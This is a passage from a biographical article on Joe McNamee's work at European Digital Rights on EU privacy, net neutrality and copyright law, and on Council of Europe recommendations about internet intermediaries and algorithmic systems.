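# Joe McNamee: career at European Digital Rights and later work on digital policy

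## Education, early career and posts at European Digital Rights

Joe McNamee is a specialist in internet regulation who led European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital civil rights organisations with an office in Brussels, from 2009 to the end of 2018. He has also sat on two expert committees of the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human rights organisation. Since leaving EDRi he has worked as a consultant and advised a political group in the European Parliament. The *Our team* page of EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, lists him as Senior Policy Expert.

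| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| From late 1995 | Helpdesk, later technical support, CompuServe UK |
| About 1997 to 2009 | Consultant on telecommunications and internet policy in Brussels, probably at the firm Political Intelligence |
| September 2009 to about 2011 | Advocacy Director, also "Advocacy Coordinator", EDRi |
| About 2011 to end of 2018 | Executive Director, EDRi |
| After 2018 | Consultant, then policy adviser to a political group in the European Parliament |
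| After 2018 | Senior Policy Expert, EU DisinfoLab |

### The European institutions

Most of McNamee's work at EDRi concerned laws that three European Union institutions make together. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposals. The European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, each amend a proposal, and it normally becomes law only when both accept the same text. Negotiators from the three institutions usually settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues, which EDRi (2018) wanted to make more transparent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, was made this way. The Commission proposed it in January 2012, Parliament's civil liberties committee voted on its own version in October 2013, and Parliament and the Council adopted the final text in 2016. A regulation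 like the GDPR applies directly throughout the EU, while a directive requires each member state to pass its own law.

An advocate can try to change a text at any of these stages, but the Council is the hardest to reach. In Baker's *Joe McNamee moves on from EDRi*, an interview he gave as he was leaving, McNamee complained that the Council had "massive power and very little accountability", because national politicians could blame "the EU" for laws they had asked for themselves.

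The Council of Europe is a separate, larger organisation that has no part in any of this. Its members include countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Turkey, and it oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. It writes treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, and non-binding recommendations. A committee of experts typically drafts a recommendation, and the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopts it. EDRi had an observer's seat on one such expert committee, on new media, from October 2009. Meryem Marzouki of the French member group IRIS, not McNamee, represented it there.

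### Education and work before 2009

A 2019 Council of Europe biography lists McNamee's master's degrees in European Politics and in International Law, without naming a university. The only source that names one is *Joe McNamee*, an author profile on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure. The man it describes graduated from Bristol in Modern Languages, took an MA in European Politics and managed the Belgian office of Political Intelligence, a consultancy. He joined the site in 2003, six years before McNamee went to EDRi, so nothing in the profile directly links the two. He is very probably the same man, because the name, MA, city and field all match. The profile doesn't list a degree in International Law, which he may have taken later.

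McNamee told Rand (2018), in *An Interview with Joe McNamee Executive Director of EDRi*, that his first internet job was on the UK helpdesk of CompuServe, an early commercial online service. He started there at the end of 1995 and later moved to technical support. About two years after that, he went to Brussels, where he spent the next "11 or 12 years" at a lobbying firm working for the European association of internet service providers.

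Sources date the start of McNamee's career differently because some count from his helpdesk job and others from his policy work. According to openDemocracy's undated author page, *Joe McNamee*, he has worked in the internet sector "almost continuously since 1995", while the Council of Europe dates his work on internet regulation from 1998. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that gave him an award in 2018, places him at CompuServe in 1995 and counts eleven years of internet policy work before 2009 (EFF, 2018). The sources still differ by about a year on when his policy work began, since his CircleID profile says he joined Political Intelligence in 1997 to help set up its Brussels office.

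That profile leaves out CompuServe and lists two jobs before 1997, first as a regulatory affairs consultant and then as adviser to an Irish Green member of the European Parliament. Both jobs could have come before the helpdesk job, or the Parliament job could fill the gap that "almost continuously" implies. If the profile is his, McNamee had worked inside the Parliament long before he lobbied it for EDRi.

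According to the Council of Europe's *Speakers' biographies*, he led three Commission-funded research projects at the consultancy and worked on two EU laws, the E-Commerce Directive and the ePrivacy Directive. The biography does not name the projects, but one may have been a study of naming, numbering and addressing (domain names, telephone numbers and IP addresses) that he wrote for the Commission with Tiina Satuli, a colleague at Political Intelligence. CircleID has an article based on the study.

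Both directives were relevant to McNamee's next job, at EDRi. The E-Commerce Directive, adopted in 2000, limits the liability of companies that carry or host other people's content for what their users do. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. Internet providers wanted limited liability for commercial reasons, while EDRi defended it because a company that is liable for its users has a motive to monitor them. On this point, at least, McNamee did not have to change his position when he moved from an industry client to a civil liberties network. He told Rand that he had spent over eleven years on similar issues "from an industry perspective" and thought he could use the experience to protect citizens' rights.

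### What the Brussels office changed

Digital rights groups from several European countries founded EDRi in June 2002 because the EU was making more and more of the decisions that affected them. Seven years later, it was still "mainly a community that organised its work via a handful of mailing lists" (EDRi, 2018). Volunteers from the member groups represented it where they could. Andreas Krisch of the Austrian group VIBE!AT, for instance, sat unpaid on a Commission expert group on radio-frequency identification tags, which met 16 times over 22 months.

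McNamee started at EDRi on 1 September 2009. EDRi's *Annual Reports 2009-2010* (2010) describe the job as a project supported by a grant from the Open Society Institute, George Soros's foundation, with three tasks: to develop a campaigning agenda, work out a communications strategy and train other organisations active in the field. In February 2010 EDRi brought 50 people from 31 privacy and civil rights organisations to the European Parliament for two days to meet each other and learn how the EU works. McNamee also wrote a weekly internal report for members on which parliamentarians from their own countries had tabled amendments or asked questions, and on what was happening in Council working groups, whose discussions the public could not normally follow.

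EDRi's best example of the difference this made is web blocking, the compulsory blocking of websites by access providers. When the Commission proposed it in March 2008, there was little reaction. EDRi said this was because nobody was in a position to follow the Commission's output. When the Commission tried again in 2009, EDRi raised the alarm, and opposition formed at national level and within the Commission. The comparison is plausible, but it is a single case, and EDRi was assessing its own project.

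EFF had opened an office in Brussels before McNamee joined EDRi, although it wrote in 2018 that no digital rights advocacy groups were based there when he joined. In February 2007, Boing Boing (2007) welcomed Erik Josefsson as the person who would staff the office, and EDRi's member list of December 2010 still shows EFF with a European office in Belgium. EDRi's report for those years refers to the "re-establishment" of its Brussels office, which implies that it had an earlier one. EDRi later said that it had lacked a "sustained presence" in the city, which is a safer description. *Buttarelli and McNamee awarded 2019 International Privacy Champion Awards* (Hulefeld, 2019) reports that McNamee, accepting a privacy award in January 2019, said he "wasn't starting from scratch" in 2009. He also thanked the people who had built the network before him.

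### Titles, staff and the division of work

EDRi hired McNamee as "Advocacy Director", though the report that gives this title also calls him "Advocacy Coordinator". He still had the second title when he wrote for the free-expression organisation Index on Censorship about a parliamentary committee's vote on web blocking on 14 February, almost certainly in 2011. EDRi's *Annual Report 2011* (2014) lists him as Executive Director, so he probably took that title in 2011 or shortly afterwards, although openDemocracy's author page says he had held it "since 2009". The new title fits the change in his job, since he had no permanent colleagues to direct until 2011. He worked under a small board drawn from the member organisations.

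In September 2011 the office grew from one full-time employee to three when Marie Humeau and Kirsten Fiedler joined as advocacy managers. McNamee told Bits of Freedom, a Dutch member organisation, that Fiedler was the only person ever to work for EDRi who had not applied, and that he had asked her to give up a secure job for one with "zero job security and mediocre pay".

At their general assembly in spring 2012, the members decided to professionalise the organisation and enlarge the office. According to EDRi's *Annual Report 2012* (2014), EDRi moved to bigger premises that year and recruited a senior office manager. By the time of EDRi's *Annual Report* for 2013, Fiedler was Managing Director. She had begun with advocacy on net neutrality and data protection, then took over fundraising, finances, communications and the coordination of the network. That left McNamee freer to work on policy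 and represent EDRi in public. The office had eight staff by March 2018 and nine by that autumn. Membership rose more slowly, from 29 organisations in 2010 to 35 in 2013 and 39 around the time McNamee left.

### Funding

Foundation grants paid for most of this. In 2009 and 2010 combined, EDRi took in about €173,000, including €158,000 in grants, and spent €188,000, of which €111,000 went to the Brussels project.

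EDRi's summary gives its 2012 income as €233,310, but the listed sources add up to €274,545. The difference equals one grant of €41,235 from the Open Society Foundations, which the summary probably leaves out. Open Society supplied about 30 per cent of the higher total.

By 2013 EDRi's income came from somewhat more varied sources. Foundations provided 57 per cent, and nearly 25 per cent came from a grant from the Commission, which EDRi spent much of its time lobbying. Companies provided 7 per cent, and fees from members and observers only 1 per cent.

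EDRi spent €666,000 in 2018, McNamee's last year, about seven times its yearly average for 2009 and 2010. In 2019, foundations again provided most of its income, giving 68 per cent of €926,000 (EDRi, 2020). Companies gave 9 per cent, including €15,000 each from Twitter and Microsoft. EDRi campaigned on rules that affected both companies, but their donations were small relative to its budget.

### The handover in 2018

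When McNamee joined EDRi, he said he would stay for ten years in total. On 29 March 2018, he, Fiedler and three board members announced that the time had come for him to step down at the end of the year, and that Fiedler would follow in the first quarter of 2019. EDRi was preparing to restructure its management, and according to the announcement, the next Executive Director would "mostly take over the functions of the current Managing Director", which was Fiedler's role rather than McNamee's.

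In June, while the search was under way, EDRi (2018) set out its plans. Policy work would remain its main strength, and the most important new directions were campaigning and closer cooperation between national groups. The organisation expected the 2019 European elections to produce a less receptive Parliament and wanted more influence on governments in the Council.

EDRi chose Claire Fernandez, deputy director of the European Network Against Racism and a former adviser to the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, as its new executive director. She started on 19 November 2018 and overlapped with McNamee for about six weeks. EDRi's *Welcoming our new Executive Director Claire Fernandez!* (2018) lists her duties as strategy, financial oversight and daily management, in line with the plan announced in March. The organisation kept growing after McNamee left, and Fernandez reported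 in *EDRi's leadership transition* (2024) that its budget had almost tripled and its Brussels team had doubled since 2018.

The evidence suggests that McNamee left EDRi at the end of 2018. The Council of Europe gives that date, Fernandez recalls taking over then, and by January 2019 both Bits of Freedom and Hulefeld were calling him the former executive director. However, a line above the March 2018 announcement on EDRi's website refers to a leadership change "that happened in 2019". Someone must have added that line later, since it describes in the past tense what the letter below it presents as a plan. It may reflect Fiedler's exit, which EDRi had planned for early 2019. When Baker asked McNamee what he would do next, he said he was taking a break and had not decided.

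## Campaigns on privacy, net neutrality, copyright and enforcement by companies

### The General Data Protection Regulation

McNamee told Baker that the fight over the GDPR was the biggest campaign he had ever seen. EDRi was working on the law before the Commission had drafted a proposal, he told Rand, and it met policymakers from all three EU institutions. It also ran a website, protectmydata.eu, where it published an analysis of the proposal and the amendments it wanted.

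He singled out the disputes over profiling, the definition of personal data and purpose limitation. He thought all three stemmed from the difficulty people have in seeing how companies use their data, and especially how companies merge it.

The definition of personal data matters because the GDPR applies only to such data. A company that files someone's browsing history under a number instead of a name could argue that the law does not cover it. The final text rules out most such arguments because it covers information about anyone who can be identified, even indirectly, for example through a cookie. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their health or income. The GDPR lets people object to it in many cases and restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Purpose limitation prevents a company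 from collecting data for one stated purpose and reusing it for an incompatible one. Of these rules, this one applies most directly to merging data, because merged data is usually no longer used for its original purpose.

McNamee thought EDRi had achieved "everything that was politically achievable at the time", although the law left it unclear which kinds of online tracking were legal. He was judging his own campaign, and he did not attribute any specific GDPR clause to EDRi in either interview. The letter announcing his departure lists the new privacy rules among EDRi's successes and includes thanks to the member organisations and the Brussels team for them.

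McNamee said the big technology companies lobbied in their own names and through many trade associations, some of them new. An "association of the associations", the Alliance for Data Protection, repeated the message, and a think tank appeared with remarkably similar views. He called this "American-style lobbying" and thought its worst effect was on officials' trust in civil society. During the GDPR negotiations, officials still believed people who said they represented civil society, but by 2018, he said, the lobbying had poisoned that trust.

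He also accused Google of spreading the story that the GDPR helped Google and hurt everyone else, to discourage other countries from passing similar laws. He called the story absurd. It is plausible on its face, because a large company can absorb compliance costs more easily than a small one, but he was right that it was useful to opponents of privacy law.

### ePrivacy and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation in January 2017 to replace the 2002 directive, with new rules on cookies, tracking and the confidentiality of messages. In 2018 McNamee forecast that governments would come to support it for commercial reasons. Google and Facebook were taking most of the advertising revenue that publishers needed, and weak privacy rules favoured the companies that already held the most data. He expected this shift "sooner rather than later", but would not predict that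 the law would pass before the 2019 elections.

He was wrong. The member governments took until 2021 to agree on a negotiating position, the talks with Parliament stalled, and in February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. One weakness in the forecast was already visible in 2018. Publishers competed with Facebook for advertising, but they also relied on tracking, and the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory noted that year in *Copyright Directive* that both Facebook and the publishers opposed a tougher privacy law.

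The 2002 directive therefore remains in force, and the EU is now negotiating changes to it and to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have narrowed the definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council, which agreed its position on 21 October 2026, wants to keep the existing definition. The Council's position would also change the cookie rules and add wording on pseudonymisation, which The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes as a technique that makes data harder to link to a person.

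Artificial intelligence is the more contentious part. A proposed Article 88bis would let AI companies use personal data by default, without consent, on the ground of "legitimate interest". The privacy group noyb called the member states' decision "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). EU DisinfoLab, where McNamee now works, objects to the wider reuse of data and to weaker protection for sensitive facts that companies infer about people. He raised the subject of such inferences in 2018, when he told Baker that "extrapolated data" would be the next big issue as AI made more decisions. He also complained that companies were promoting a debate about ethics as a substitute for legal protection.

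Two of the disputes he remembered from the GDPR, over the definition of personal data and the limits on reuse, are therefore open again, although the GDPR has not yet changed.

### Data retention and Safe Harbor

McNamee criticised the EU institutions most sharply for what they did after losing in court. The Data Retention Directive of 2006 required telecoms companies to store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. He told Rand that police mostly needed such data within three months and almost never after six months to a year, so even the directive's six-month minimum was longer than police usually needed. The Court of Justice of the EU annulled the directive in April 2014, as Eurozine's *The European Union's fight for digital rights* recounts. Digital Rights Ireland, an EDRi member, had brought one of the two cases, so the credit belongs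 more to EDRi's members than to its Brussels office.

McNamee told Baker that most member states then kept their national retention laws and that the Commission chose not to act against them. He feared that this would become a way of making law, with measures staying in force after a court had ruled against them. Courts in some countries, including Austria and the Netherlands, did strike down the national laws, so the original ruling had more effect than he suggested.

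Safe Harbor, a scheme from 2000, let American companies receive Europeans' data if they declared they followed certain privacy principles. McNamee said everyone in the field knew it did not work. He recalled a hearing in about 2004 at which speaker after speaker praised the scheme until a woman from Andersen Consulting said her firm did not comply because it could not. Andersen Consulting became Accenture in 2001, so he probably misremembered the date or the company. He also believed, less certainly, that the Commission had delayed a report on the scheme by a year to make "the evidence fit the policy".

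The court overturned Safe Harbor in 2015 in a case that began with a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who later founded noyb. McNamee claimed that the Commission announced Safe Harbor's successor, Privacy Shield, before starting to negotiate it. This was an exaggeration, because talks on reforming Safe Harbor had begun before the ruling, but the Commission did announce Privacy Shield before the text was finished. The court struck down Privacy Shield in 2020, and the Commission adopted a third arrangement in 2023.

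### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, regardless of sender or content. In the December 2014 essay *Net neutrality*, McNamee defined it as users' ability to reach any point on the network and use any service without discrimination by those who run the infrastructure.

McNamee thought competition would not protect net neutrality. He told Rand that a new video service cannot threaten to take its business away from an access provider such as Verizon, because the service may never have been Verizon's customer. Verizon, however, controls the only route to millions of people and can charge for it.

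The 2014 essay connects this to privacy. An access provider that abandons neutrality can hope to charge subscribers for their connection, online companies for privileged access to those subscribers, and advertisers for information about what the subscribers do. To sort traffic or sell profiles, the provider has to examine what it carries, sometimes including the content of each data packet. Encryption makes both harder, so large providers gain a commercial reason to oppose it, as security agencies do. They also have the equipment to block content when a government asks.

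Net neutrality and privacy are linked, but less closely than the essay implies. A provider can slow down or favour a service by its network address without reading any messages, as McNamee's list of blocking methods shows. A neutral provider can also spy on its customers. Net neutrality removes one motive for surveillance, but other laws have to deal with the rest.

The Commission's 2013 proposal would have let providers restrict traffic "to prevent or impede serious crime" without a court order. McNamee argued that this contradicted the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. EDRi campaigned through the website savetheinternet.eu and a booklet, Fiedler and McNamee's *Netneutrality*. The booklet answered common objections and used the Netherlands as a case study. Member groups also contributed to it, so McNamee shares the credit for this campaign more clearly than for any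 other.

The EU adopted Regulation 2015/2120, its open internet law, in November 2015. It requires equal treatment of traffic, with exceptions for legal obligations, network security and congestion. McNamee called it imperfect but hard to overturn, and contrasted it with the American rules, which a regulator had adopted under Obama and removed under Trump. The Court of Justice has since interpreted the regulation in several cases about mobile tariffs. *European Union and the Right to Open Internet* starts from those judgments and asks whether open internet access should count as a human right. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act, which would move the open internet rules into a broader telecoms law.

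### ACTA

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty that the EU negotiated with the United States, Japan and other countries to enforce trademarks and copyright. McNamee objected mainly to a vague clause that obliged governments to "promote cooperative efforts within the business community". He read it as encouragement for internet companies to police their customers by private agreement. The European Parliament rejected the treaty on 4 July 2012 by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, and it never came into force.

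In *Mobilisation for digital rights* (2016), an essay for openDemocracy that EDRi republished, McNamee wrote that advocacy in Brussels alone would not have defeated ACTA and that a huge grassroots campaign had shown politicians how much citizens cared. He thought the Commission had learned from the defeat and now preferred a series of small "voluntary" schemes, which gave campaigners no single vote to organise around. He therefore argued for permanent advocates in Brussels and the national capitals as well as grassroots campaigns.

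### The case against enforcement by companies

McNamee's objection to ACTA was part of an argument he made throughout his time at EDRi. In his early article for Index on Censorship, he had already complained that policymakers wanted to replace laws and courts with "terms of service and the whims of internet access providers".

The argument starts from a gap in human rights law. The European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter allow a state to restrict free expression only by law, and only where this is necessary and proportionate. These duties don't bind internet companies, which can restrict whatever they like through their terms of service.

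McNamee argued that governments exploit the gap by pressing companies to do what the state could not lawfully order. They may threaten legislation, as happened when British access providers agreed to block child abuse material, or promise protection from lawsuits. Companies police their customers under such schemes, which are usually called self-regulation. "It is not 'self' and it is not 'regulation'", he wrote. His favourite example was Amazon's decision in 2010 to stop hosting WikiLeaks, which had published secret American documents. He attributed the decision to government pressure, but Amazon denied this at the time and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms. Even if he was right, WikiLeaks had no free speech claim against Amazon because it is a private company.

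Companies then remove too much. Under the E-Commerce Directive, a host avoids liability for illegal content if it acts "expeditiously" once it has "actual knowledge" of it, but the directive does not define "actual knowledge". Hosts delete content when in doubt, because they risk a lawsuit if they leave something illegal online and usually risk very little if they delete something legal. McNamee wrote that this directive and a similar American law of 1998 had led to the deletion of significant amounts of legal content, though he gave no figures.

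A law has to survive public debate, and judges can annul it, but an informal arrangement avoids both. McNamee pointed out that in ten years nobody had reviewed the British blocking scheme or explained whether it was meant to stop deliberate or accidental access. He suspected that it had also reduced the pressure to catch offenders. As evidence, he cited a minister's statement, six months after the first blacklist, that the Foreign Office had not asked other countries to remove such sites. He also cited a BBC report of 660 arrests out of 20,000 to 30,000 people the police had identified. These facts fit his suspicion but hardly establish it, because the police could have lacked the resources to pursue that many suspects even without blocking.

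The argument has a practical problem because no court could rule in advance on every disputed post on a large platform. McNamee's essays do not solve it, although in his later work for the Council of Europe he returned to how companies should moderate content.

He applied the argument again in March 2018, when the Commission recommended that platforms remove illegal content faster. EUbusiness' *EU Commission's Recommendation* (2018) quotes him as saying that the Commission was pushing "voluntary" censorship to avoid legislation that courts could review. An unsigned EDRi article that July, *The Commission's new filtering adventure* (2018), complained that the Commission had data only on how much companies deleted and how fast. It also predicted a binding law by September. The Commission did propose one on terrorist content that month, so in this case voluntary measures were a step towards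 the kind of legislation he had said they were meant to avoid.

### The Copyright Directive

The Copyright Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2016, put pressure on companies through the law itself. Article 13 of the proposal, later Article 17, dealt with platforms such as YouTube that host large amounts of user-uploaded material.

Record companies, collecting societies and other rightsholders wanted platforms to be liable because of what they called the "value gap", the difference between what platforms earned from creative work and what they paid its creators. Under the E-Commerce Directive, a platform could host a song without a licence until the owner complained. Rightsholders said this weakened their position in negotiations, since YouTube could offer a low price knowing that the music would appear anyway. They argued that liability would give platforms a reason to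 buy licences and put them on equal terms with services that already paid.

The Commission's text explicitly required filtering technology. Parliament's version of September 2018 and the final text did not mention it, so supporters said that fears of upload filters were overblown. The consumer organisation BEUC (2019) explained why the wording still led to filters. A platform must obtain permission from rightsholders. Without it, the platform is liable for what its users upload, unless it has made "best efforts" to get permission and to keep the protected works off its service. No platform can license every work or have staff check every upload, which leaves software that compares each file with a database of protected works.

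Such software can recognise a piece of music but cannot reliably tell a copy from a parody. The European Copyright Society, a network of academics, added that the rule would favour YouTube, which already had a filter, over newcomers that would have to build or buy one.

Parliament's legal affairs committee backed the directive on 20 June 2018. In EDRi's *MEPs ignore expert advice and vote for mass internet censorship* (2018), McNamee asked whether parliamentarians would publicly support "such an awful proposal" just before the 2019 elections. Parliament did adopt the directive, by 348 votes to 274, on 26 March 2019, three months after he left EDRi. The Council approved it in April, with six countries voting against and three abstaining, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre. Germany voted in favour but added a statement that it aimed to apply Article 17 without upload filters.

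Under the safeguards in the final text, users may upload quotations and parodies, platforms have no general duty to monitor, and people can complain when a platform blocks something lawful. Years of opposition probably helped secure these safeguards, but EDRi was one part of a coalition that also included libraries, academics and technology companies.

Poland asked the Court of Justice of the EU to annul the main parts of Article 17. In its *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the court agreed with the article's opponents that platforms must in practice check content before publication, and that they need automatic filters where there are many files. It found that this limits freedom of expression but upheld the article because of its safeguards. It also ruled that a filter which cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful content would breach users' rights.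 The court's findings matched McNamee's account of the incentives, but it rejected the legal conclusion that campaigners drew from that account.

EDRi's *What happens next with upload filters in the EU* (2022) found the ruling somewhat reassuring because platforms must keep lawful works available, while they only have to make their best efforts to block infringing ones. But EDRi doubted that users could prove a filter was faulty when its workings are a trade secret.

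Article 17 is still law. The Commission began a review of the 2019 directive in May 2026, but Szczepanski (2026), in *Copyright*, reported that the Commission would rather pursue a separate initiative on generative AI, live piracy and performers' payments than reopen the directive. In November, Germany and ten other EU countries called for new copyright rules for AI, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026).

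### The charge of working for Google

Supporters of the directive often dismissed its opponents as a front for Google. CREATe reported that in June 2018 Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the directive, and other members urged colleagues not to give in to "misinformation funded by the US tech giants". GESAC, the group of European authors' societies, described its opponents as organisations "more or less tightly linked to Google" in its *Response to tech lobby attacks on creators*.

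The charge had some basis. EDRi belonged to Copyright for Creativity, the coalition that coordinated the Save Your Internet campaign against filters. About two thirds of the coalition's money came from a trade association whose members included Google and Facebook. Corporate Europe Observatory examined the links and rejected the accusation. The coalition named its funders publicly, each member had a veto, and EDRi regularly fought the same companies over privacy.

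The watchdog also counted 765 meetings on copyright between lobbyists and the Commission since November 2014. The record industry's federation had 37 of them and Google had 22. The €31 million that the music industry claimed Google had spent lobbying against the directive included the entire EU lobbying budgets of every association and think tank Google belonged to.

McNamee replied, in his interview with Baker, that nobody could criticise the directive without being called part of the "Google machine", even though Google did not oppose its crucial elements. He had a point about filters, since YouTube already used one and TorrentFreak's *Article 13* reported in November 2018 that YouTube's chief executive now favoured checking uploads before publication. But Google did oppose Parliament's version of the liability rule, and it had good reason to oppose the new right for press publishers, which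 threatened Google News. EDRi and Google wanted the same result in some votes for different reasons. Google could accept filters if they protected it from liability, whereas EDRi objected mainly to the filters.

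## Council of Europe work on online platforms and artificial intelligence

McNamee worked on Council of Europe texts from 2014 to 2021, first for EDRi and later as an independent expert.

| Work | McNamee's status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on human rights violations online, 2014 | Co-author, for EDRi | Expert paper |
| Committee on internet intermediaries | Participant | Recommendation of March 2018 |
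| Committee on automated data processing and artificial intelligence | Member | Study of 2019, recommendation of April 2020 |
| Helsinki conference on artificial intelligence, February 2019 | Conference rapporteur | Conference report |
| Committee on freedom of expression and digital technologies, 2020 to 2021 | Member, and rapporteur for one text | Guidance note of May 2021 |

### How a committee of experts works

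A committee of experts has a limited term, usually two years. Its terms of reference list the texts it must produce. One or more members, called rapporteurs, write the drafts, which the whole committee revises until it agrees on a final version by consensus. That version then goes to a steering committee of government representatives. The steering committee can adopt a guidance note itself, but only the Committee of Ministers can adopt a recommendation.

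Guidance notes, like recommendations, do not bind states. However, the European Court of Human Rights cites recommendations when it interprets the Convention, so they can influence the law indirectly.

The committee that McNamee joined in 2020 had 13 members, four of them government officials, but the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020) lists 52 participants for its first meeting. The others came from national governments, the European Commission, campaign groups and companies such as Microsoft. They could comment on the drafts, but the members made the decisions. The distinction appears in McNamee's 2019 Council of Europe biography, which describes him as a "member" of the committee on artificial intelligence but says he "participated" in the earlier one on internet intermediaries, the companies that carry, host or organise other people's content.

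### The 2014 paper

In April 2014 the Committee of Ministers adopted a guide to the rights that internet users already had under the European Convention. EDRi then drafted an expert paper on how well those rights worked in practice. *Human Rights Violations Online* (McNamee and Fernández Pérez, 2014) examined six case studies and what remedy the people affected had. McNamee wrote it with Maryant Fernández Pérez, EDRi's junior advocacy manager. The views were the authors' own and did not commit the Council of Europe.

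Their first case was Eircom, Ireland's former telephone monopoly, which had agreed to act against illegal file-sharing to settle a lawsuit. Contractors for the music industry collected the IP addresses of suspected file-sharers and passed them to Eircom, which matched them to customers and sent out warnings. After three warnings it cut a customer off for a week, and after four, for a year. No Irish law set out this procedure, and Eircom itself ruled on any objections. In 2010 it sent about 400 warnings to the wrong people.

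The Irish High Court accepted the scheme as part of a lawful contract. The judge remarked that people without a connection could walk to their local town centre and get online for about €1.50 an hour. The paper responded that over 73 per cent of the population lived in rural areas, where many customers probably had no other provider. It argued that nobody had properly tested whether a year offline was a necessary or proportionate penalty.

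The second case concerned Delfi, an Estonian news site. Readers had posted illegal comments about a businessman under a lawful article. Delfi filtered out certain obscene words and removed the comments once he complained, but the Estonian courts still held it liable. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Delfi's freedom of expression. McNamee and Fernández Pérez argued that a site in Delfi's position could protect itself only by deleting any comment that carried a risk, including legal ones.

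The case was then pending before the court's Grand Chamber, which also ruled against Delfi in June 2015. But it treated the comments as clearly unlawful hate speech, and in 2016 the court sided with two Hungarian defendants over comments that were merely offensive. The paper was right about the incentive, but the court has kept the rule narrower than its authors feared.

They were more ambivalent about the "right to be forgotten". They welcomed the remedy and the clearer law that came from a May 2014 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU, which allowed Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, to ask Google to stop listing old newspaper notices about his debts when people searched for his name. But Google now faced penalties if it refused a valid request, and had no clear legal duty to refuse a bad one.

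A chapter on British internet filters made a similar point about government pressure. Access providers had introduced the filters "voluntarily". The default settings blocked almost 10 per cent of the 100,000 most popular websites and applied the same restrictions to five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds. The chapter is weak evidence of McNamee's own views, because EDRi (2014) credits it to the Child Rights International Network.

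In other examples the state was responsible. The Dresden police collected about a million phone records, covering at least 40,000 people, around a demonstration in 2011. French copyright law stopped teachers from using material that teachers in Estonia could use freely. Both complaints were serious but had little to do with the paper's main conclusion, which was about companies.

The paper concluded that users can often get redress, except when a company restricts them "voluntarily". Under the Convention, states have a negative obligation not to interfere with rights and a positive obligation to protect them. The paper found it unclear how much encouragement a government could give a company before breaching the negative obligation, and when the positive obligation required the government to step in. It asked the Council of Europe for guidance on how the Convention applies to "a public space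 that is privately owned".

### The recommendation on internet intermediaries

On 7 March 2018, the Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation on the roles and responsibilities of internet intermediaries. Under the recommendation, any demand that a public authority makes of an intermediary must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate if it interferes with human rights, and states "should not exert pressure on internet intermediaries through non-legal means". In adopting it, 47 governments endorsed in principle an argument McNamee had been making for years.

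An expert committee had worked on the text for more than two years, a period that included a public consultation. EUbusiness' *Council of Europe takes world-leading step towards protecting online rights* (2018) includes EDRi's response, in which McNamee called the initiative "very welcome" and "a crucial first step towards protecting the pillars of democracy in the digital age". EDRi itself was slightly less enthusiastic and described the text as "not perfect". It had answered the consultation, attended several expert meetings by invitation, and thanked the Council of Europe for including its comments. EDRi did not identify those comments, so its influence on the text is plausible but cannot be measured.

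The rule against informal pressure is also hard to enforce. If a minister privately asks a company to remove more content, there is no order for a user to challenge. In the same month, the European Commission issued a recommendation for faster removals, which McNamee condemned as a way to bypass the courts. All EU member states also belong to the Council of Europe, so they were involved in both approaches.

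### The committee on artificial intelligence

The next committee dealt with automated data processing and "different forms of artificial intelligence". Its mandate covered 2018 and 2019 and followed a 2017 study of algorithms and human rights. It produced a study of who is responsible when AI systems cause harm, and a draft recommendation on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. McNamee helped prepare both, according to Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs* (2019), a report on a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum. The study's rapporteur was Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, who argued that those who deploy such systems and profit from them must be held responsible for the damage.

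The Committee of Ministers adopted the recommendation in April 2020. Under the recommendation, states should assess how an algorithmic system may affect human rights before using it and at regular intervals afterwards, and ensure people can contest its decisions. Companies should check their own systems for such risks, tell people when an algorithm is used in important decisions about them, and provide a way to complain. Their responsibility to respect human rights does not depend on whether the state enforces it.

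McNamee gave his own view at the forum in November 2019, saying that AI generally belongs to the powerful and that its side effects can do real harm to the people least able to defend themselves. He wanted rules under which it "must not be profitable to cause harm" or significant risk, and thought a democratic society should refuse some applications altogether. He also rejected the idea that regulation stifles innovation, arguing that clear rules give everyone a predictable framework. This is true for a company that is unsure what the law allows, but less so for one whose product the rules would forbid, as some of his proposals would.

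In June 2019 he had sounded more conservative. Digital Watch's *Emerging technologies and human rights* reports that he argued lawmakers could adapt established instruments, such as the European Convention, and did not need to reinvent them. The two positions are compatible because the Convention already contains the rights but binds states, so states still have to make rules for companies.

In 2018 he had raised with Baker a concern about what companies infer about people. A shop, for instance, may infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. She has no chance to withhold this information, and if the guess is wrong she may never find out. The Committee of Ministers took up a related concern in a declaration of 13 February 2019 on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes. The ministers warned that companies can use detailed knowledge of people to steer their choices,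 and asked states to consider protection beyond existing privacy law. EuroDIG's *Emerging technologies and human rights* (2019) lists the declaration as background reading for the June discussion.

### The Helsinki conference and the dispute over ethics

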